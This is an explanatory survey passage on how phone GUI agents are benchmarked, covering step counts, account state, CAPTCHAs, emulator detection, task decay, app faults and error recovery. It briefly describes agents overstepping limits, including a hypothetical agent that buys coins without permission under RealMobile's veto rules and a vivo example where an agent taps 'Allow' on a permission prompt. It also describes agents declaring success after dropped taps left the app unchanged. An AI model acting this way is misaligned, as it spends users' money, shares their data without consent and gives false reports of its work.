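The number of steps recorded for a task depends on the agent as well as the task, so it doesn't measure difficulty independently of agents' performance. The often-quoted figures of 27.8 and 14.3 steps come from an agent's runs, including failed ones, with a limit of 50 steps. On the same 201 MobileWorld tasks, GUI-Owl-7B averaged 20.6 steps and UI-Venus-72B averaged 34.2. GUI-Owl often gave up early, while UI-Venus kept going without getting much further, and neither completed more than 10.4% of the tasks.

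A reference run is a better basis because it is known to reach the goal without detours. Gu and colleagues built these runs from commands, and three outside reviewers checked each one.

| Whose steps | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, all MobileWorld tasks | 14.3 | 27.8 | 1.9 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 18.4 | 39.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.4 | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.1 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
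| Reference solutions (commands) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Measured by the reference solutions, MobileWorld's tasks are about one and a half times as long as AndroidWorld's, not twice as long. These solutions leave out the tasks that require looking at the screen, about one in eight. Their steps are also commands, and one command can replace many taps. Deleting a particular video takes seven steps on the screen but three by command, including a check that the file is gone. A step count therefore means little without a description of what the agent can do in one step.

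Even an exact step count can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Deleting forty files one at a time takes at least forty taps, but the agent makes the same easy decision each time, and the files still on the screen show what remains to be done. Repetition is harder when the agent has to remember its progress. In one MobileWorld task, an agent renaming a batch of files lost track of which ones it had finished and kept renaming them, which ruined the result.

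Short tasks can be very hard. One VenusBench-Mobile task is to start an audio recording and pause it between 14 and 16 seconds. This takes only a few taps, but an agent that needs several seconds to read a screenshot and respond can easily miss the two-second window. None of the nine agents completed more than 10% of the tasks that involve watching a changing screen, and the two with the highest overall scores completed none. A setting only three taps away can also be hard to find if it is behind an unfamiliar icon, and the tap count doesn't include that search.

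### Human time and human success

The time a person needs does include searching and thinking. In other fields, it also tracks how hard AI models find a task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of each task from which models passed and failed it, using item response theory, which a later section explains. They then compared the estimates with human times that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected for tasks ranging from single computer operations to AI research. The relation is close to a straight line once the times are on a logarithmic scale:

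ln h = s·b + c

Here h is the human time in minutes, b is the fitted difficulty, s is the slope and c is a constant. The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation on 158 tasks and got a slope of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.90. Each additional unit of difficulty therefore multiplies human time by e^0.80, or 2.23, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.5. On this line, a task that takes a person two minutes and one that takes ten are ln(5)/0.80, or about two units, apart. Both teams used METR's timings, so the second result confirms the calculation but adds little independent evidence. Liu and colleagues also tried their line on Cybench, a set of security challenges, where 92.3% of the predicted times were between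 half and double the recorded ones.

None of this work used phone tasks, and some phone tasks would probably fall far from the line. Pausing the recording takes a person about twenty seconds, yet agents nearly always fail at such tasks. Typing a long message on a phone takes a person minutes, but an agent can enter the whole text in one action. How long a task takes a person also depends on their experience. METR timed people who knew the field but had not seen the task. Someone who uses an expense app every day will be much faster than someone opening it for the first time.

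Human success rates have similar problems. Most of the engineers' failures in AndroidWorld's human baseline were misreadings and slips, so an agent that copies text exactly may find those tasks easy. Most people can draw the letter A on a screen or circle a banana in a photo, but no agent completed more than 11.1% of such tasks in VenusBench-Mobile. Success rates also don't distinguish between tasks that nearly everyone completes, even if one takes ten times as long as another.

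### Labels and lists of capabilities

Testers can have annotators judge what a task requires instead of timing people. Gong and colleagues rate each task from level 1 to level 4 on perception, understanding, decision, action and memory. One task, rated level 3 for memory, has the agent read eight text messages as they arrive and copy those containing certain keywords into a note, in order. Level 4 is for tasks that depend on earlier requests, such as deleting the first two of four notes that the agent created one request at a time. AndroidWorld's tasks are mostly at the lower levels.

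Unlike a single number, these ratings can show why two tasks with the same number of steps differ. Agents' results also varied somewhat with the ratings, averaging 17.5% on tasks at the two lower levels of perception and 10.3% at the two upper levels. The difference is modest, and perception may not fully explain it, since tasks that are demanding in one respect are often demanding in others.

One level can also cover tasks of very different difficulty. The top level of understanding includes both vague requests and conflicting ones, which the app can't fulfil, such as switching to a black theme that doesn't exist. The Gemini agent completed 56.3% of the vague requests but only 4.6% of the conflicting ones. A label of "hard" is even less informative. The MAI-UI Team gave it to nearly half the tasks in MobileWorld-Real, yet their best agent completes 92.2% of that benchmark.

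A task's difficulty is hard to judge from its description alone. Krsteski and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict fitted difficulty from the text of the instructions. Within a benchmark, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the fitted values, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Adding the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and available actions raised this to 0.30. Annotators who try the task themselves can presumably do better.

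### Why these measures miss faults in the environment

Testers normally set a task's reference run, human time or capability label before the agent starts, so a login that expires halfway through a run doesn't lengthen the reference run. Testers can plan for some disturbances, and Gong and colleagues' level 3 for decision includes coping with pop-ups. But an unplanned pop-up doesn't change the task's label.

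Measurements taken during a run don't isolate what the task demands. An agent takes extra steps when it has to close pop-ups and when it gets lost, and the step count doesn't separate the two. People's completion times on a live app include that day's delays as well as the work itself.

Agents' scores can drop when an app's layout changes, even if the task stays the same and the app works normally. Gong and colleagues ran 20 tasks on a phone layout and again on a tablet in landscape, with the same instructions and goals. The GPT-5.1 agent's score fell from 40% to 20%, and GUI-Owl-7B's from 15% to zero. Each task is worth five percentage points, so the individual drops are uncertain, but seven of the nine agents did worse on the tablet and none did better.

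Fitted difficulty depends on the environment because it is estimated from agents' results. If testers count a run with an expired login as a failure, the task will appear harder. Researchers could look for this effect by timing people on phones that work properly and checking whether agents find the live versions of the tasks harder than those times predict. Any extra difficulty could come from the environment, but it could also come from unfamiliar apps. Researchers would first have to fit the line between human time and difficulty on phone tasks, because Messier's 30 benchmarks include desktop programs and websites but no phones.

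## Real accounts, logins and fraud checks

Much of what a commercial app shows depends on the user's account. Two people who search for the same headphones in the same shopping app may see different prices and suggestions, and one may still have last week's items in the cart. The same instruction can therefore lead a phone agent to different screens, and sometimes to a different correct outcome, depending on who is signed in. AndroidWorld avoids this because all its apps work without a login. Results on a live benchmark depend on the account and on the checks that companies run on whoever is using it.

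### How an account changes the task

Saved data can make a task shorter. One task in *MobileBench-OL* is to set a company address. The first agent has to go through the whole set-up, but once the app has saved the address, later agents can skip part of the work. Saved settings can also affect unrelated tasks. If an agent turns on "senior mode" in the shopping app Pinduoduo, the interface stays changed for every later task until someone turns the mode off.

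The account can change the right answer. One RealMobile task is to compare a phone's price in two shopping apps and add the cheaper offer to the cart. If the test account has a new-customer discount in one app, another tester may find that the other app is cheaper. Similarly, "the first video on my home page" is a different video on almost every account. The account can also change the steps, since a paid membership may remove advertisements that the agent would otherwise have to close.

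RealMobile's "triple support" task allows for one such difference. The user wants the agent to like, favourite and give a coin to the latest video from a Bilibili channel called Movie Hurricane. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* divides the task into four sub-goals, each worth a quarter of the score:

1. Find the channel's latest video.
2. Like it.
3. Save it as a favourite.
4. If the account has coins, give the video one. If it has none, end on the video's page with no coin given.

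An empty account doesn't lower an agent's score, but it does make the task easier. An agent that forgets about the coin scores 0.75 on an account with coins and fails the task. On an empty account, the same agent leaves the page as the fourth sub-goal requires, so it appears to score 1.

The account also changes as agents use it. Suppose it starts with two coins and a tester runs four agents one after another. If the first two do what the user asked, the other two start the task with no coins. Likes cause a similar problem, because tapping the like button on a video the account has already liked removes the like. To give all four agents the same task, the tester would need four matching accounts or a way to restore the account after each run.

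### Logins, permissions and CAPTCHAs

Live apps also interrupt users to verify their identity or ask for consent. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* sorts more than fifty causes of trouble into fourteen types, with a rule for how Xiaomi's agent should respond to each. Some types, such as network errors and empty search results, have little to do with the account. The table gives the report's descriptions of six types that involve the account or require the user's consent.

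| Interruption | When it appears | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user isn't signed in or the session has expired | Stop and ask the user to log in |
| Password | The page needs an account, app or lock-screen password | Stop and let the user enter it |
| CAPTCHA | The app shows a puzzle, a slider or another test for a human | Stop and ask the user to complete it |
| Identity check | The app needs the user to prove their identity or confirm a sensitive operation | Stop and ask the user to confirm |
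| Permission request | The phone asks about access to the location, camera, microphone, storage or notifications | Stop and ask the user to grant or deny it |
| Payment confirmation | The app needs a payment password, fingerprint, face scan or text-message code | Stop beforehand and hand back control |

Apps can require a text-message code at login as well as at payment. Some Chinese services also require real-name authentication, which links an account to a person's official identity.

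In all six cases the agent should stop, so an agent that responds perfectly still hasn't done what the user wanted. What happens next depends on the tester. A run on MobileWorld-Real can continue once the user has solved a CAPTCHA, but if nobody is there to take over, the same CAPTCHA ends the run. (A later section explains how testers count interrupted runs.)

Developers don't all agree on how an agent should respond to a permission request. Xiaomi's rule is to let the user decide. vivo's developers interrupted their agent with permission prompts during data collection, and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives tapping "Allow" as an example of a successful recovery. Both rules are defensible, because a map app needs the phone's location to plan a route from it, but the location is still the user's to share. An agent trained on one rule could score lower under the other even if it operates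 a phone just as well.

### Why many apps need a physical phone

Many commercial apps check the device as well as the user, looking for signs that they are running on an emulator. One computer can run many emulators at once, which makes emulators convenient for operating fake accounts in bulk. An app that detects an emulator may close, block the login or demand further verification. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes such detection as common among mainstream commercial apps and gives it as a main reason for using physical phones. Detection also makes the interruptions in the table hard to study on an emulator, since an agent can't reach an app's payment page if the app won't start.

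Some real apps do run on virtual devices. Tencent used about 900 virtual Android machines and about 300 physical phones to run real apps for online training, according to *HyMobileAgent*. Xiaomi also runs some commercial apps in its sandboxes, choosing those that stay stable there and have relatively mild fraud checks. Testers can therefore build a live benchmark on emulators, but only from apps that work on them. Those apps probably interrupt users less than the ones left out.

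### Keeping phones and accounts working

Large developers maintain pools of devices for this work. Most pools serve training as well as testing, and the figures below are approximate.

| Source | Devices | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* | Hundreds of phones, dozens of tablets and hundreds of sandboxes | 100 commercial apps on phones |
| *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* | Over 100 phones | Over 150 |
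| *HyMobileAgent* (online training) | 300 phones and 900 virtual machines for real apps, plus 1,000 virtual machines for simulated apps | 30 real and 34 simulated |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | Hundreds of phones | – |
| *MobileBench-OL* | 3 phones | 80 |

MobileBench-OL runs 1,080 tasks on three phones, so evaluating one agent once takes 360 tasks per phone. A larger pool of phones saves time but needs more upkeep, because any phone may go offline, lose a login or trigger a fraud check at any moment.

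A scheduler keeps tasks away from phones that aren't fit to run them. In Xiaomi's system, each phone keeps an up-to-date record of its installed apps, available accounts and current fraud-check risk. When an idle phone requests work, the scheduler gives it a task only if the record meets the task's requirements. Alibaba's scheduler also checks phones and accounts beforehand, and it can move a task elsewhere after a failure. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, it blacklists an unhealthy phone until a person has inspected it.

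People make the repairs that software can't. Xiaomi's maintainers can view and operate a phone through a web browser, for instance to sign in again after a session expires. RealMobile uses test accounts, which also keeps agents away from anyone's private messages and money.

This upkeep affects how hard the test is. Before a phone joins Xiaomi's pool, staff install the apps, sign in to the accounts and deal with likely interruptions such as permission prompts, so the agent starts with fewer obstacles than it would on many people's own phones. But test accounts could also make the test harder, because an account that performs automated tasks all day may attract more fraud checks than an ordinary customer's. The balance between these effects probably differs from pool to pool, so the same tasks on the same apps could be harder for one team's agents than for another's.

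### Actions that nobody can undo

A sandboxed benchmark can let an agent message the wrong person because the tester will erase the message before the next run, but on a live app a real person receives it. One RealMobile task is to look up how many followers Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, has on three platforms and then send him a private message on Douyin. Sixteen models took the benchmark, so he could have received sixteen messages from one round of testing. If the testers used the same account for every model and didn't clear the conversation, later agents might also have seen what earlier ones wrote.

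Purchases cost money as well. RealMobile's testers end a run at the final confirmation page, so the agent does all the searching and comparing but never pays. MobileBench-OL sometimes puts the stopping point in the instruction. In one task, the agent has to arrange a courier delivery and check the price, but stay on the page before submitting the order. This protects the tester's money but removes a decision from the test, because a real user would probably just ask for the delivery, and the agent would have to work out when to hand control back.

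To undo reversible changes, *MobileBench-OL* includes 255 reset tasks, such as turning off senior mode or clearing a search history. An agent carries them out after each round of testing by following detailed instructions. In a human check, 92% to 97% of the resets worked, depending on the part of the benchmark, which leaves roughly 14 of the 255 undone.

Some changes to an account can't be reset. For example, an app may let each account check in only once a day, so a second agent using the same account that day finds it already checked in. MobileBench-OL passes a run if the agent taps the check-in button or if the page shows that today's check-in is complete. The second agent can therefore pass just by opening the right page, which makes its task a little easier than the first agent's.

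Irreversible mistakes also limit what researchers can learn from a failure. In a sandbox, they can restore the screen just before the mistake, try a different action and see whether the agent then succeeds. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* explains that vivo's developers can work out the correct action after a failure on their phones, but can't return to that moment to try it.

RealMobile has veto rules for the worst mistakes, such as messaging the wrong contact, deleting the user's data or making an unauthorised payment. Each task's veto conditions are fixed in advance, and meeting any of them reduces the score to zero however many sub-goals the agent completed. For the triple-support task, the conditions are buying coins, paying for a tip or giving several coins without the user's permission, and acting on the wrong video. Elsewhere, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes the veto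 more broadly, as covering any coin given without explicit authorisation. The narrower version makes more sense because the user has asked for triple support, which includes a coin.

Suppose an agent finds the video, likes it and favourites it, then sees that the account has no coins, buys some without asking and gives one. It has reached all four sub-goals, so it would score 4/4 = 1 without the veto, but with the veto it scores 0. An agent that stopped after the like would score 2/4 = 0.5, so partial credit now ranks it above the agent that bought coins. Both runs count as failures in the success rate.

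A veto changes the success rate only when an agent reaches the goal in a forbidden way. Neither score shows how often agents do harm, because an agent that never opens the app also gets zero. A separate count of vetoed runs would show that. Vetoes also catch only the mistakes the test's designers thought of. If the agent followed three unrelated channels on its way to the video, none of the listed conditions would apply.

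### The tasks that live benchmarks leave out

The simplest way to deal with a task that nobody can reset is to drop it. The MAI-UI Team did this for MobileWorld-Real with tasks that depend on a particular past order, cart or bank card. But people often want help with these tasks, such as returning the shoes they bought last week, reordering yesterday's lunch or taking the most expensive item out of the cart.

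The effect on the score depends on how many such requests there are and how well agents handle them. Let q be the share of real requests that the benchmark leaves out, p₁ the success rate on the kinds it includes and p₂ the success rate on the kinds it omits. The benchmark measures p₁, while the success rate in real use is (1 − q)p₁ + qp₂. The benchmark therefore overstates real performance by

q(p₁ − p₂)

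In a hypothetical example, if a benchmark omits 20% of requests and an agent completes 90% of the included kinds but 50% of the omitted ones, the benchmark overstates the agent's success rate by 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points. It would understate performance if most of the omitted requests were as easy as repeating yesterday's lunch order, which may take only a few taps. Returning the shoes is probably harder, since the agent has to find the right order and choose a reason and a refund method.

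Developers make similar cuts in training. Tencent's automated pipeline for collecting training runs covered 113 apps and mini-programs but filtered out instructions that needed a login, a code scan or financial verification. For the later stage of reinforcement learning on live apps, *HyMobileAgent* kept only 30 real apps, because logins, text-message codes and real-name checks made the others too hard to reset and run at scale. It added 34 simulated apps to restore some of the lost variety. These limits on training don't show that the HyMobileWorld test has the same gaps.

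In an example from the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, an agent was asked to compare the price of some headphones on two shopping platforms and order from the cheaper one. It compared the prices but failed at the checkout because the account had no payment method. The developers' procedure keeps the successful part as a training example and rewrites the request to leave out the purchase. An agent trained this way can get little practice with checkouts, and this won't lower its score on a benchmark that stops at the same point.

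Testers can prepare the account instead of dropping the task. For some of the requests it collects, vivo records preconditions such as an active login or a linked bank card, so that its system can set up the phone beforehand. This works for a condition that stays true, like a linked card, but less well for one that the task uses up, such as an order that the user can return only once.

*MobileBench-OL*, by contrast, states that researchers can log in with any account without affecting the evaluation's outcome. This is reasonable for many of its tasks. Searching for a singer works on any account, and the grading rules often check only whether the agent tapped the right button or reached the right page. An agent that opens the list of unpaid orders could pass even if the list is empty.

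But the claim is too strong as a general rule. One task is to like posts by people the user follows, and a new account may follow nobody. Another is to play news about the stocks on the user's watchlist, so the watchlist can't be empty. The benchmark also uses resets because saved settings and addresses can affect later runs. Comparing two agents is still fair if they're tested on the same account in the same condition, but a score from a new account may not match one from an account with years of use.

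Sandboxes can include the tasks that live benchmarks leave out. In Tencent's simulated apps, the developers choose the starting data, including contacts and past orders, so they could ask every agent to return the same pair of shoes and restore the order after each run.

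## Changing screens, pop-ups, delays and lost taps

Two runs of a task on a live app can differ even on the same account in the same condition. The company may have moved a button or changed a price since the first run, or an advertisement may cover the screen or a tap may get lost during the second. Changes between runs can make a task easier, harder or impossible, while problems during a run nearly always make it harder.

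### What changes between runs

An app update can rename a button, move it or put it behind a menu. Older automation software finds elements by stored identifiers, and *HyMobileAgent* notes that these break with every cosmetic update. A phone agent looks at a new screenshot each time, so it should cope better, but it can still act on a layout it learned earlier. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) saw this in *AndroidReality* when they changed display settings such as theme and orientation on AndroidWorld's phone. Agents tapped where the button would normally have been, got no result and tapped the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times. An update that moves a button can cause the same mistake. It also makes any recorded route to the goal out of date, so a grader that compares an agent's taps with that route will mark a correct run as a failure.

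Companies often show a new layout to only some users at first, a practice called A/B testing. The company's server can decide who gets it, so two phones with the same version of an app may show different screens. A sequence of taps recorded on one phone may not work on the other, and an agent that learned the old layout may succeed on only one. If a tester always runs one agent on the first phone and another on the second, the effect of the layout will look like a difference between the agents. Choosing the phone at random for each run prevents this.

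Personalised feeds change their content while the layout stays the same, so an agent that repeats yesterday's taps opens a different video. A stored answer that names the first post on the home page may be wrong after the next refresh. The agent's taps can also influence what the app recommends, so one run may change the feed for the next.

Prices, rankings and new posts can change the right answer even if every button stays where it was. A benchmark that relies on a stored answer will then fail an agent that correctly reports today's price. Benchmarks can avoid this by checking less. In one *MobileBench-OL* task, the agent must open the top-ranked novel in a reading app and change its font and font size. The success rule checks that the agent opened the ranking and chose the right font settings, but not which novel it opened. The rule still works when the ranking changes, but it would also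 pass an agent that opened the second novel on the list.

### Task decay on live websites

Most published figures on task decay come from benchmarks that run on live websites, so they are only a rough guide to phones. Researchers have checked Mind2Web, a 2023 set of recorded website tasks, at least twice. *WebCanvas* (2024) checked 780 of the tasks and found that 96 (12.3%) no longer applied. About a year later, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 at random and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded route.

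These two figures don't show how fast decay sped up, because they count different things. A task with an outdated route may still be possible, so at most 47% of the tasks in that sample could no longer be completed. The WebCanvas figure probably understates decay, because WebCanvas left out tasks tied to particular dates, which expire soonest.

Dead tasks lower every agent's score. If a share d of the tasks has become impossible and the agent completes a share p of the others, its measured success rate is

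(1 − d)p

With 12.3% of tasks no longer working, an agent that completes 80% of the rest scores 70%. The benchmark looks ten points harder than when it was new, though neither the agent nor the working tasks have changed. A sandboxed benchmark with fixed app versions doesn't lose tasks this way.

Removing dead tasks solves this problem, but people disagree about which tasks are dead. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved expired booking dates into the future and excluded 55 tasks as too outdated to repair that way. These appear to be the same tasks that the makers of the web agent Browser Use excluded in 2024. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), many of them were difficult but still possible. The paper also reports that another developer, Skyvern, made tasks easier while updating them. For example, a request for a five-star cookie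 recipe became a request for one with at least 4.5 stars, which takes much less searching.

*Back to Basics* (2026) reports how such choices affected one agent's score. The team removed 107 WebVoyager tasks, including 48 it classed as impossible and 16 with outdated text. The agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks. The model judge had accepted 17 of the agent's runs on the removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were possible or the judge passed runs that had failed. Editing the task list alone raised the score by nine points, which is as large as many of the gaps between rival models.

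Online-Mind2Web, the 300-task benchmark that Xue and colleagues built from surviving, rewritten and new tasks, has no published list of impossible tasks. The *Back to Basics* team removed only 20 of its tasks, on nine sites that blocked the team's network, and the score rose only slightly, from 25.7% to 26.1%. Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks with others of similar difficulty. *Emergence WebVoyager* recommends formally removing dead tasks and recalculating all earlier scores without them, which requires every team to publish its results for each task.

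Testers can automate part of the upkeep. *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded runs on the live website and keeps a task if at least three replays reach the recorded final page. If fewer do, a capable model tries the task with the correct target spelled out, and the task stays if the model succeeds. The replays don't need a model, but they can reach the right page even after the answer on it has changed. A task that fails both checks may still be valid but too hard for the checking model. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reduces the need for upkeep by grading the information the agent finds, whichever site it comes from. This suits research questions better than tasks such as changing a setting in a particular app.

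Phone testers, unlike web testers, can keep an old version of an app, and *MobileBench-OL* lists the version of each of its 80 apps so that they can do this. An old version still shows today's feed and prices, though, and the company may eventually stop supporting it. The same paper reports one of the few direct measurements of how app updates affect phone agents. Two months after building the benchmark, its team installed the latest versions of the apps, and agents' performance changed by no more than 5%. Two months is a short time, and an overall score can stay steady while some tasks break and others become easier. Still, the result suggests that updates alone explain little of the 30- to 60-point gaps between AndroidWorld and live benchmarks that were only months old.

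### Faults during a run

The table describes six common faults, most of which appear in the catalogues of Liu and colleagues or *MobileBench-OL*. Logins, CAPTCHAs and permission requests also interrupt runs, but for these the agent often has to hand control to the user, as the previous section explained.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Typical wrong response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement or trial offer | A picture or offer over the page, often with a small close button | Follow the offer, or close the page underneath | Close the offer and check that the page is still there |
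| Update or rating prompt | A box asking the user to update or rate the app | Start the update, or close the box and declare success | Decline and return to the task |
| Slow loading | A spinner, or grey shapes where the content will be | Tap too early, or conclude that there are no results | Wait and look again |
| Frozen screen | The same screen after every action | Repeat the tap until the steps run out | Wait, then restart the app and check what it saved |
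| Dropped tap | The same screen as before | Carry on as if the tap had worked | Notice that nothing changed and tap again |
| Late tap | The same screen at first, then a new one | Tap again, so that the second tap lands on the new page | Wait and look before repeating anything |

Liu and colleagues read the failed runs of open-source agents on disturbed phones and found four recurring patterns. In one, described above, the agent repeatedly taps an outdated position. In another, the agent doesn't notice that a tap was lost and works through the rest of its plan on an unchanged screen. Its account of the run then makes sense from start to finish, and it may declare success without having changed anything.

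The other two patterns follow pop-ups. Some agents treat the pop-up as part of the task and go through its screens until they run out of steps. Others close it correctly, then restart the task, resume at the wrong point or stop as if they had finished. These agents had completed the same tasks without the interruption. A test that only checks whether an agent can find the close button would miss failures that happen after the pop-up closes.

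After a dropped tap or a late one, the next screenshot still shows the old screen, so the agent can't tell at first which happened. Tapping again immediately is right if the phone dropped the tap but can be wrong if the tap is late. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the button. A second tap on a tab that is already open does nothing, but a second tap on "add to cart" may add a second item. Waiting for one more screenshot uses a step but often shows whether the tap was dropped or late.

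Some developers add a rule to stop agents from repeating an action endlessly. *HyMobileAgent* describes one that requires an agent to list other routes after it gives the same action three times in a row, before it continues. Such a rule can interrupt legitimate repetition. In the *MobileBench-OL* novel task, the agent has to tap the button for a smaller font several times in a row, and each tap works. Checking whether the screen changed as expected would distinguish this from a real loop.

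Liu and colleagues tested a broader set of checks. Before each action, the same model checks for repeated failures, a last action that didn't have the expected effect, something covering the screen, and a screen that no longer belongs to the task. If it finds a problem, it gets a few steps to fix it. On AndroidWorld without added faults, these checks reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 44 to 35. The agent's weaknesses therefore caused some failures even without added faults, and live apps probably expose those weaknesses more often.

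The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* provides the best evidence on how often such problems decide the outcome of a live run. It sorts every failed run of Qwen 3.7 Plus on MobileWorld-Real and AndroidDaily by failure pattern.

| Failure pattern | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Misread the screen | 24.7 |
| Couldn't find a function deep in an app | 19.5 |
| Pop-ups, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages | 18.2 |
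| Repeated an ineffective action | 14.3 |
| Mishandled a slider, scroll wheel or date picker | 9.1 |
| Lost track of what it had already done | 6.5 |
| Other | 7.7 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 72.7% on MobileWorld-Real, so it failed 27.3% of the runs that counted. If the shares in the table hold for that benchmark alone, preventing every failure in the pop-up row would have raised its score by about five points. Also preventing the repeated-action failures, many of which began when an app didn't respond as expected, would have raised it by about nine points in total. Both estimates exclude environment errors.

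The team attributes 52% of the failures to conditions that simulators rarely contain, counting misread screens and sliders as well as pop-ups. In a typical misreading, the agent took the grey hint in a search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. The 52% figure probably overstates what live apps add, because sandboxed apps can have grey hints and date pickers too, whereas advertisements and paywalls are much more specific to commercial apps.

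### How faults accumulate

A fault that rarely matters on any one step can matter a good deal over a whole task. Suppose a fault disturbs each step with probability q, and the agent recovers from it with probability r. A step turns out well if no fault occurs, which has probability 1 − q, or if a fault occurs and the agent recovers, which has probability qr. These add up to 1 − q(1 − r). Over n steps, the agent's success rate without faults is multiplied by

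(1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

The next table uses q = 0.05, or one disturbed step in twenty. The two lengths are the average step counts of a GPT-5 agent on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. The rates are illustrative and weren't measured on live apps.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Factor over 14.3 steps | Factor over 27.8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With r = 0.7, an agent that would complete 80% of the tasks on a phone with no faults completes about 64% of the shorter ones and 53% of the longer ones. The same fault rate lowers completion more on longer tasks, so two of the meanings of "harder" from the first section, longer tasks and a worse environment, compound each other. The loss depends on the product q(1 − r), so halving the share of faults the agent fails to recover from helps exactly as much as halving the number of faults.

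The formula assumes that faults and recoveries are independent and equally likely at every step. Real faults tend to cluster. A poor connection slows one page after another, and many advertisements appear only when an app opens, so a long task in one app may trigger fewer of them than a short task across four apps. For a given average fault rate, clustering raises the average success rate because more runs have no faults. If half of all runs had q = 0.10 and the other half had no faults, the factor over 27.8 steps would be 0.71, compared with 0.66 when every run has q = 0.05. Using an average length also exaggerates the loss somewhat, since short tasks lose less than the formula implies and the loss on long tasks can't exceed 100%.

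Recoveries can also depend on one another, which may shift the success rate in the opposite direction. An agent that can't find the close button on one advertisement will probably fail on the next one like it. Closing a pop-up or waiting for a page also adds steps, which exposes the run to more faults and brings it closer to the step limit.

*MobileBench-OL* allows a rough check of the formula, because it ran the same 310 tasks with and without artificial faults. The fault rate was 20% per step, and a person needs an average of 5.61 steps per task. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 61.0% to 56.8%, which the formula reproduces with r = 0.94. M3A, an agent that came with AndroidWorld, fell from 40.7% to 16.5%, which implies r = 0.26. Another AndroidWorld agent, T3A, fell from 21.6% to 5.8%, a larger drop than the formula allows even if the agent never recovers. The agents probably took more steps than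 a person would, so they met more faults than the calculation assumes. The formula therefore helps show how losses build up with task length, but it predicts an agent's score poorly from reference step counts.

### Recovery from a first error

*AndroidFlux* measures recovery from errors separately from success on a whole task. Its errors are agents' own mistakes rather than app faults, but they can leave an agent in a similar position. For example, a tap on the right button that has no effect counts as an execution error, and the agent sees the same unchanged screen after a dropped tap.

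The team had each of six agents attempt 112 AndroidWorld tasks, and people looked for the first error in each of the 672 runs. They chose one run for each of 80 tasks, excluding runs whose only error came at the first or last step. To test another agent, the software restores the phone to the point just after the error. It replays the recorded actions in 65 cases and loads a saved copy of the emulator in the other 15. The new agent receives the earlier steps as if it had taken them itself, with no hint that anything has gone wrong. It passes only if it repairs the damage and finishes the task within the remaining steps.

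The first two score columns below compare this with a fresh start on the same 80 tasks. The other three columns cover a larger set of 312 cases, in which a model located the errors and the team also restarted the agents just before each error.

| Agent | Fresh start (of 80) | After the error (of 80) | Fresh start (%, 312 cases) | Just before the error (%) | Just after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
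| MobileRun | 63 | 54 | 79.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 46 | 34 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43 | 21 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 40 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 41 | 43 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 30 | 28 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 34 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 44.6 |

Mobile-Agent-v3-32B completes 12 fewer tasks after an error than from a fresh start, and MobileRun completes nine fewer, but the error explains only part of each drop. On the larger set, both agents score about ten points lower when they take over another agent's unfinished run, even when no error has occurred. The error lowers Mobile-Agent-v3-32B's score by another five points and MobileRun's by three. Gemma-4-31B does better after an error than from a fresh start on the 80 tasks, but errors still hurt it. On the larger set, it gains eight points from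 the progress it inherits, then loses seven to the error.

Dividing the last column by the one before it roughly estimates r for a single mistake. The result is 0.68 for GUI-Owl-32B, 0.90 for Mobile-Agent-v3-32B and 0.96 for MobileRun, so the 0.7 in the earlier example is near the low end. The result for Gemini Flash 3.8 is slightly above 1, which is more likely due to chance than to errors helping the agent. These values may not apply to live apps, where the agent also has to deal with advertisements and pages that won't load.

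The software around a model affects recovery as well as overall scores. MobileRun uses Gemini Flash 3.0 and adds steps for checking progress and making new plans. It completes 54 of the 80 tasks after an error, while the model by itself completes 22. More reasoning before each action helps less reliably. It lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery rate from 41.3% to 27.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 27.5% to 45.0%.

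Some errors are also easier to repair than others. An agent that enters 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35 only has to correct the number, whereas one that has taken a wrong route must first realise its mistake. Across 18 agents, an error in the first three steps lowered the success rate by 8.8 points, compared with 3.4 points for an error after at least seven steps. A single value of r doesn't capture either difference. *AndroidFlux* restores only the first error in each run, so it can't show whether an agent that has already recovered once is as likely to recover the next time.

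## Grading a run when the app's data cannot be read

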